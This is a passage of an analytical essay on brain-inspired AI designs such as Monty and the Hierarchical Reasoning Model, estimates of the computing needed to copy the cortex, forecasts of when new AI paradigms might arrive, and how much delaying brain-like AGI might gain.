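In *Thousand-Brains Systems* (2025), the project's researchers tested Monty on 77 everyday objects in a simulator. Monty learned each object from 14 angles and then had to recognise it and work out which way it was turned. It learned by adding points to a stored model of the object, so it didn't need the many rounds of small corrections that backpropagation requires. Learning new objects also doesn't have to disturb what it already knows.

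The researchers compared Monty with vision transformers, which are conventional neural networks that split images into square patches. Monty needed less computation to recognise an object, even when they let it see only one side to make the comparison fairer. It needed far less when it could move around the object and choose informative views.

These results support the idea that movement and explicit models of objects can reduce the computation needed. But the task suits Monty unusually well, since a simulator can give it the exact position of its sensor, and each object keeps its shape. A vision transformer can learn to sort photographs of a thousand kinds of things, including animals that bend and objects half hidden behind others. The evaluation covered only the perception of three-dimensional objects, and *The Thousand Brains Project* calls Monty a "simple, first-generation implementation".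 Language, mathematics and long-term planning are still goals for the project, although Hawkins thinks columns handle them in the same way as they handle physical objects such as cups.

### The Hierarchical Reasoning Model

*Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (Wang, Li and colleagues, June 2025) seemed to show that a small network modelled on the brain's layout could beat LLMs at reasoning. The network used three ideas from neuroscience: brain areas form a hierarchy, higher areas work more slowly, and signals loop back so that the brain can refine its first response. Most of the researchers worked at Sapient Intelligence, a company in Singapore.

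The Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM) has two modules:

1. The fast module updates its internal state several times, while the slow module's state stays fixed.
2. The slow module then updates once, using the fast module's result, and this gives the fast module a new context to work in.
3. After a few such rounds, HRM produces an answer and a score for whether to stop.
4. If it doesn't stop, it goes through the whole process again from its latest state, up to 16 times.

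Training corrects only the last update of each module instead of sending the error back through every step. Wang and colleagues consider this more realistic for a brain, which would otherwise have to store its whole recent history and replay it backwards.

ARC-AGI-1 is a set of puzzles with coloured grids. The solver sees a few pairs of grids, works out the rule that turns the first of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. HRM scored 40.3% with only 27 million weights and about 1,000 training tasks, while OpenAI's o3-mini scored 34.5% and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 scored 21.2%. HRM also solved nearly all of a set of very hard Sudoku puzzles on which the LLMs scored zero.

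ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, then tested HRM on puzzles it had kept off the internet. HRM scored 32%, according to ARC Prize's *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI*. This was impressive for such a small model and suggested that HRM had not simply overfitted the public puzzles. HRM scored 2% on the harder ARC-AGI-2, which ARC Prize did not count as meaningful progress.

ARC Prize then changed one part at a time to find out what produced the score. Replacing HRM's two modules with an ordinary transformer of the same size lowered it by at most about 5 percentage points. Nobody had tuned the transformer's settings, and HRM used more computing, so even that small advantage may not be due to the hierarchy.

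The outer loop in step 4 mattered much more. Letting the model refine its answer once raised the score by 13 points, and going from one pass to eight doubled the score. Most of the benefit came during training. A model trained with up to 16 passes scored more than 15 points higher on a single pass than a model trained with only one.

Training on varied versions of each puzzle also helped. Wang and colleagues had created up to 1,000 versions per puzzle by rotating the grids, flipping them and swapping their colours. ARC Prize found that 300 worked almost as well, and that 30 came within 4% of the best result.

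The comparison with LLMs was less fair than it looked because HRM had trained on the example pairs from the test puzzles, though not on the answers. During the test, it received a label for each puzzle instead of the examples, so it couldn't attempt a puzzle whose label it had never seen. When ARC Prize trained it on only those puzzles, without the other 560 tasks, it still scored 31% on the public set, compared with 41% for the full version. Most of its ability was therefore specific to the test puzzles.

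In *Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, Ge, Liao and Poggio (2025) reached similar conclusions about the hierarchy. They removed the slow module and doubled the number of layers in the fast one. The simpler network did about as well or slightly better, and trained in 1 hour 48 minutes instead of 4 hours 21 minutes. They also pointed out that HRM's supposedly brain-like training closely resembles the way developers train diffusion models, which generate pictures by gradually removing noise. Both methods avoid sending errors back through time but still need a way to send them back through the layers.

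In *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, Rodrigues and Kang (2026) compared HRM with four other networks on hard Sudoku puzzles. Networks that repeatedly refined an answer did better than those that didn't, but one with a single module solved slightly more puzzles than HRM. The roles of HRM's two modules also varied by task, which doesn't fit a simple division between a slow planner and a fast worker. In Sudoku, the developing solution was mainly in the slow module, and freezing that module after the first step cut accuracy by 9.1 points. In mazes, the developing path was in the fast module.

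*Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?* (2026) found that HRM's repeated refinement can settle on any of several stable answers, some of them wrong, and that the model tends to keep the first one it reaches.

A smaller successor, the Tiny Recursive Model, replaces HRM's two modules with one network used repeatedly. With 7 million weights, it scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2, according to ARC Prize. It also depends on puzzle labels. *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (2025) reports that the model's score fell to zero with a blank or random label, and that almost 11 points of its normal score came from voting among 1,000 attempts.

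### Which copied features have helped

Using only part of a network at a time has helped in very large models. In the 76-billion-weight SpikingBrain, each token goes through only a few of many "expert" sections, which Pan and colleagues compare to specialised circuits in the brain. Ordinary LLMs such as Mixtral use the same method without pulses. The NorthPole chip has saved a great deal of energy by keeping memory close to processing, though on much smaller models than the leading LLMs.

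Refining an answer over several passes has clearly helped small networks solve puzzles. Here too, the idea copied from the brain was already part of ordinary engineering. The Universal Transformer, introduced in 2018, applied the same layers repeatedly and could learn when to stop.

Spiking has not made large language models (LLMs) more capable, and its energy savings depend on chips that few people have. HRM's use of two processing speeds added little even in a small model. Column-like modules have worked well in Monty's simulator but have not been tested on tasks as large as those LLMs handle.

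## How much time and computing a copied algorithm could save

The human brain gives a rough idea of how much computing a copied algorithm would need. A person learns a language, a trade and much else in thirty years on about 20 watts, while developers need data centres to train the leading LLMs. If the difference comes from a better algorithm, training a copy could take very little computing, but much of the difference may have other causes.

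### The computing in a lifetime

Comparing a brain with a training run requires an estimate of how many arithmetic operations a computer would need each second to do what a brain does. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, consulted more than 30 experts and compared several ways of working this out. He gives most weight to estimates that count what the brain's parts do. For example, the brain has about 100 trillion synapses. If each one passes on a pulse about once a second, and a computer needs ten operations to reproduce the effect of a pulse, the total is

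100 trillion × 1 × 10 = 10¹⁵ operations per second.

Any of these inputs could be well off, and Carlsmith finds totals from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ plausible. Erasing one bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy in any machine, so the brain's 20 watts can erase at most about 7 × 10²¹ bits a second. Partly for this reason, he thinks there is less than a 10% chance that a computer would need more than 10²¹ operations a second. He thinks 10¹⁵ is more likely than not to be enough.

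Thirty years is about 10⁹ seconds, so if the brain does the equivalent of 10¹⁵ operations per second, a thirty-year-old's brain has done roughly 10²⁴. According to Our World in Data, which uses figures from the research nonprofit Epoch AI, the largest known training run is GPT-6 Astra's, at about 9.4 × 10²⁶ operations. The table shows how much the comparison depends on the estimate of the brain's computing speed.

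| Brain's operations per second | Over thirty years | Compared with GPT-6 Astra's training |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | 10²² | 94,000 times less |
| 10¹⁵ | 10²⁴ | 940 times less |
| 10¹⁷ | 10²⁶ | 9 times less |
| 10²¹ | 10³⁰ | 1,100 times more |

The figure for GPT-6 Astra is uncertain too. According to Our World in Data's *Notable AI models*, Epoch AI's best-supported estimates could be wrong by a factor of 3 either way, and its most speculative ones by a factor of 31. About half of the notable models in the database have no figure, including many of the newest.

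A 940-fold saving in computing would be worth only a little over four years of growth at the recent rate. Epoch AI finds that the computing used to train the leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. The saving would make more difference to groups that can't afford a big data centre. For a company that has one, the amount of computing a human brain does in a lifetime is already cheap. Lee (2025), in *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, estimated that the largest data centre of December 2025 could do more than 20 training runs the size of GPT-4's each month. That is about 4 × 10²⁶ operations, or 400 human lifetimes at Carlsmith's central figure for the brain.

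### Learning from less

People also learn from far less text than LLMs do. A child has come across something like 100 million words by thirteen, which would make about 150 million by twenty. Alibaba trained its Qwen3 models on 36 trillion tokens, or roughly 27 trillion words, which is about 180,000 times the twenty-year-old's total.

Some of this gap exists because text has been plentiful and developers had little reason to use less of it. In the BabyLM challenge, which began in 2023, entrants train language models on at most 100 million words. The organisers reported that the first year's winning designs outperformed models trained on trillions of words. But the tests mostly covered grammar and sentence understanding, and no entry came close to a modern assistant in knowledge or reasoning.

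Learning from less data usually takes more computing. In the second BabyLM challenge, entries that used more computing tended to score higher. Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write new documents related to the ones in its training text, then trained other models on the mixture. This achieved up to about 60% of the benefit of 20 times as much original text, but writing the extra documents also took computing.

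Game-playing programs also use more computing to learn from less data. EfficientZero V2, from 2024, had about two hours of play to learn each of 26 Atari games, and it beat the human score on 15 of them. It did this by planning inside a learned model of the game and reusing old play, which took a lot of computing for each moment of experience. It did very badly at Private Eye, where rewards are rare and a player has to explore for a long time, scoring 100 when people score about 70,000. A copied cortex might likewise need very little data but a great deal of computing.

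### Why a person is a poor yardstick

People use what they already know when they learn something new. In 2018 Rachit Dubey and colleagues removed familiar cues from a simple video game, for instance by turning recognisable objects into plain blocks. People finished the original in under two minutes, but needed more than twenty once the main cues were gone. They had relied on knowing that ladders are for climbing and spikes are dangerous. Most of that knowledge probably comes from earlier life, which the count of 10²⁴ operations includes, but the count leaves out whatever evolution contributed. Copying the cortex's innate settings along with its learning rule would capture that contribution, but someone who copied only the rule might need extra training to make up for it.

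Children also have other senses. By one estimate, the eyes send the brain about 300 million megabytes in the first twelve years of life, some 15 times the information in the largest collections of training text. But Byrnes points out that people born blind, and people who are both deaf and blind, are just as intelligent as anyone else, so the quantity of sensory data can't explain much. The BabyLM results also suggest this, because in the second year no entry that learned from pictures as well as text beat the organisers' baseline models.

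GPT-6 Astra knows more law, medicine and programming than any thirty-year-old, but an AGI could look much of that up when it needed it. Part of the 940-fold gap therefore comes from learning all this knowledge, and a better algorithm might not remove that part. The gap could also understate the saving, because nobody knows how much training an LLM would need before it could run a company alone, or whether any amount would be enough. If no amount would, the saving from a copied algorithm couldn't be measured, because there would be no LLM training figure to compare it with.

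### Checking the gaming card

Byrnes expects a much bigger saving than Carlsmith's central figure implies. His guess of about 2 × 10²² operations comes to 2 × 10¹³ a second over a thirty-year life, near the bottom of Carlsmith's range. The guess is optimistic but not absurd, especially since a machine might not need thirty years of experience. In a note to *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes assumes that training would be at least 100 times faster than growing up, partly because many copies could gather experience at once and partly because people waste so much time.

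His times for particular hardware are a little harder to reconcile. Suppose a good gaming card keeps up 10¹⁴ operations a second. Then training takes

2 × 10²² ÷ 10¹⁴ = 2 × 10⁸ seconds, or about 6.3 years.

Byrnes says that training on the card would take "many months". To finish in a year, the card would have to be six times as fast, which it might be with less precise arithmetic, or the training would have to take only about 3 × 10²¹ operations. Ten data-centre chips, each doing 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, would need 58 days, while he suggests a couple of weeks. He offers his numbers as guesses, and his argument still holds with these differences of less than a factor of ten.

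Byrnes's argument is weaker if Carlsmith's central estimate is right. One card would then need more than 300 years, and the ten chips would need nearly eight years. A thousand of those chips could finish in a month. Plenty of companies could rent that many, but probably not the tens of thousands of groups Byrnes has in mind.

Memory could be a bigger problem than speed. Carlsmith warns that factors other than operations per second often limit brain simulations in practice. At one byte for each of the brain's 100 trillion synapses, a copy would take up 100,000 gigabytes. A gaming card with 32 gigabytes could hold about 1/3,000 of that. For Byrnes to be right, most synapses would have to be redundant or hold far less than a byte of information that a machine needs.

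An estimate for one successful run also leaves out the computing used in earlier failed attempts. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* describes AI companies spending heavily on experiments to find the right training recipe before starting a large run. The first version that works may also be inefficient. If it needed 1,000 times as much computing as a human lifetime, as Greenblatt suggested, it would take about 10²⁷ operations, using Carlsmith's central figure. That is slightly more than GPT-6 Astra took, so only a handful of companies could afford it.

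### Cotra's lifetime anchor

Carlsmith wrote his report for Open Philanthropy, a funder now called Coefficient Giving. In 2020, his colleague Ajeya Cotra used his estimates to forecast "transformative AI", meaning AI that would change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She asked when developers could afford to train it. Nobody knew how much training it would take, so she used several guesses, which she called anchors.

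Her human-lifetime anchor assumed that training would take roughly as much computing as a brain does while a person grows up, starting from a figure of about 10²⁴ operations. Her evolution anchor assumed that developers would need to match all the computing that animals' nervous systems have ever done, or about 10⁴¹ operations. She gave the lifetime anchor a weight of only 5% and the evolution anchor 10%, with most of the rest going to anchors based on training artificial networks about as powerful as a brain. Her median date was around 2050.

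Developers passed 10²⁴ operations in 2022, when Google trained its language model PaLM, and the world did not change on that scale. This is strong evidence against the simplest form of the lifetime anchor, in which any decent learning method would be enough once it had a brain's worth of computing. It is not evidence against Byrnes's view that the right method is still missing. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to work on AI safety, objected in 2021 that such anchors are almost no help in predicting dates, because brains and AI systems use computing in such different ways. Cotra moved her median to 2040 in 2022, partly because she had come to think that an AI able to automate AI research might need less demanding training.

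Her two extreme anchors, which differ by a factor of 10¹⁷, are still useful for thinking about copying. Engineers who invent their own methods don't have to repeat all of evolution's search, since they have come this far without doing so. But nobody knows how much of that search they still have to do, and a successful copy would let them skip it.

### How long until the next big idea?

Another way to forecast is to ask how often big ideas arrive. In Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (May 2026), the blogger Scott Alexander responds to the argument that AGI must be far away because LLMs can't get there and something new has to replace them. He uses Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that the longer something has lasted, the longer it will probably continue. The transformer was then nine years old, so he expects an equally important advance in about nine more years. He dates deep learning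 (training networks with many layers) to 2010, so he expects an advance that big in sixteen years.

The rule follows from assuming that we have no idea how far through the wait we are. If it has lasted *a* years already, the chance that it lasts at least *x* more is

*a* ÷ (*a* + *x*)

This probability equals one half when *x* = *a*, so the median wait is *a* years. It equals three quarters when *x* = *a*/3, so there is a one in four chance that the wait ends within *a*/3 years, which is 3 years for an advance like the transformer and about 5 for one like deep learning. Alexander concludes that even people who think AGI needs another such advance should take seriously the possibility of getting it by the early 2030s.

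The savings depend a lot on which earlier advance the missing idea resembles. Alexander's list of landmarks also includes the multi-layer perceptron, an early kind of layered network, which he dates to 1967.

| Last comparable advance | Years since | One in four chance within | Even chance within | Three in four chance within |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer (2017) | 9 | 3 years | 9 years | 27 years |
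| Deep learning (2010) | 16 | 5 years | 16 years | 48 years |
| Multi-layer perceptron (1967) | 59 | 20 years | 59 years | 177 years |

Byrnes expects a learning algorithm quite unlike those in use today, which could put it in the bottom row. Alternatively, the count of years could start in 1978, when Mountcastle proposed that the cortex is uniform. After 48 years, the formula gives a 9% chance of finding the algorithm in the next 5 years and a 34% chance in the next 25. The chance of finding it within Byrnes's window of 5 to 25 years is therefore only about 25%.

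None of this refutes him, because the formula depends only on the length of the wait. Alexander recognises that ideas may get harder to find, but thinks fields usually attract enough new researchers to make up for it. AI has attracted them at an unprecedented pace, and AIs are beginning to help, so he expects the real wait to be shorter than Lindy's law predicts. That seems fair for AI research in general, but less so for research on the cortex, where many experiments need living animals. His argument also covers any new paradigm, and the next one may have nothing to do with brains or may not be enough for AGI. If only half of new paradigms would be enough, his one-in-four chance becomes one in eight.

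Alexander expects little delay once the idea exists. He says developers spent most of the five years between the transformer and ChatGPT scaling up, and the data centres now exist. He also thinks the leading companies won't risk a new paradigm while LLMs keep improving. If LLMs stall, he expects a few months of confusion while the companies try proposals "they already have lying around", and then for progress to continue from where it stopped.

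If so, a theory of the cortex would go unused until LLMs stalled, and then a large company would scale it up. The theory would mainly keep AI progress from slowing, not cause a sudden advance. But if Byrnes is right about how much computing it would need, a small group with ten chips would have no reason to wait for large companies to lose faith in LLMs.

### A race between two routes

Slowing brain research buys time only if a brain-like AGI would otherwise have come first. Suppose other kinds of AI reach AGI in year 8. Suppose also that there is a 20% chance that the brain-like route gets there in year 5, and that otherwise it comes too late to matter. Delaying this route by 5 years moves it to year 10, so the first AGI arrives in year 8 instead of year 5. The delay gains 3 years in those cases and nothing in the others, which averages 0.6 years. In general,

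average gain = chance that the brain-like route leads × the smaller of its lead and the delay.

These inputs are invented, so it is more useful to see what happens when they change.

| Case | Years gained if the brain-like route leads | Average gain |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 3 | 0.6 years |
| Delay of 2 years | 2 | 0.4 years |
| Delay of 20 years | 3 | 0.6 years |
| Other AI in year 6 | 1 | 0.2 years |
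| Other AI in year 15 | 5 | 1 year |
| Other AI in year 25, delay of 15 years | 15 | 3 years |
| 5% chance that the brain-like route leads | 3 | 0.15 years |
| 50% chance that the brain-like route leads | 3 | 1.5 years |

A longer delay soon stops helping, because AGI arrives by the other route anyway. The benefit depends heavily on the chance that the brain-like route gets there first, which sensible people could put at 1% or at 50%. It also depends on when LLMs reach AGI, and the longer they take, the more time somebody has to work out the cortex first. Much of the disagreement over brain research is therefore about LLMs. Someone who expects them to reach AGI in two or three years should see almost no point in slowing neuroscience. Byrnes thinks they never will, so for him nearly every year of delay to brain-like AGI postpones AGI by a year.

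Uncertainty about the dates changes the answer less. The other route might be equally likely to arrive in year 3, 8 or 13. If the brain-like route would have arrived in year 5, delaying it by five years then gains 0, 3 or 5 years, respectively. The average gain over all cases is 0.53 years, close to the original 0.6. A restriction with only a one in three chance of causing the delay gains an average of 0.2 years instead of 0.6.

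Delaying brain-like AI can also change which kind of AI comes first, which could matter more than a few extra months. The discussion of Bostrom's ranking used invented risks of 30% for engineered AI and 50% for brain-like AI. With those figures, any delay longer than three years in the original case would put engineered AI first in the 20% of cases where it would have come second, lowering the overall risk by 0.2 × 20 = 4 percentage points. A two-year delay wouldn't change the order, so it would gain only the two years. If brain-like AI were the safer kind, a five-year delay would raise the risk.

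### Could AI systems find the algorithm?

LLMs could also help someone find the cortical algorithm, or find it themselves, so the two routes in the race may not be separate. They already do a good deal of AI engineering. Latent.Space's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes tests in which the model chose and trained other models, labelled data, read logs and directed other AI agents, for less than $6 an hour. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called it the automated research intern he had wanted. At $6 an hour, the $500 million that Flourish raised would pay for about 9,500 copies working day and night for a year. There could soon be far more agents than that. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports an upper estimate of nearly 2 billion, assuming they run on cheap models.

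They can read all of the roughly 100,000 papers that Byrnes thinks contain the details, which no neuroscientist can. They can also test a proposed learning algorithm by running it and seeing whether it learns. If Byrnes is right about computing, training each candidate for a human-level AGI would take 2 × 10²² operations, and the largest data centre of December 2025 could have trained about 20,000 of them every month. Most bad ideas would fail in much smaller tests. This counts against his picture of an obscure group getting there first, because a large company could search far more widely.

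But training models and reading logs is work within existing methods, so it is weak evidence that an AI can invent a fundamentally different one. The 2026 proofs do make that hard to rule out. Finding the rule the cortex follows may also require new recordings from living animals, which take months or years however many agents can analyse them. AI researchers might well skip the biology and look for whatever learns fastest, and they could find an algorithm that works better than the cortex's but that neurons couldn't carry out.

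That possibility is a serious problem for anyone who wants to slow the brain-like route. Suppose that, in the original race, AIs doing research would find the cortical algorithm, or something as good, by year 7 without any new neuroscience. A five-year restriction on neuroscience then gains 2 years instead of 3 when the brain-like route leads, and 0.4 years on average. If the AIs would succeed by year 6, the average gain falls to 0.2 years. To gain more, governments would have to control what AI companies ask their own models to look for, as well as what a few hundred neuroscientists publish.
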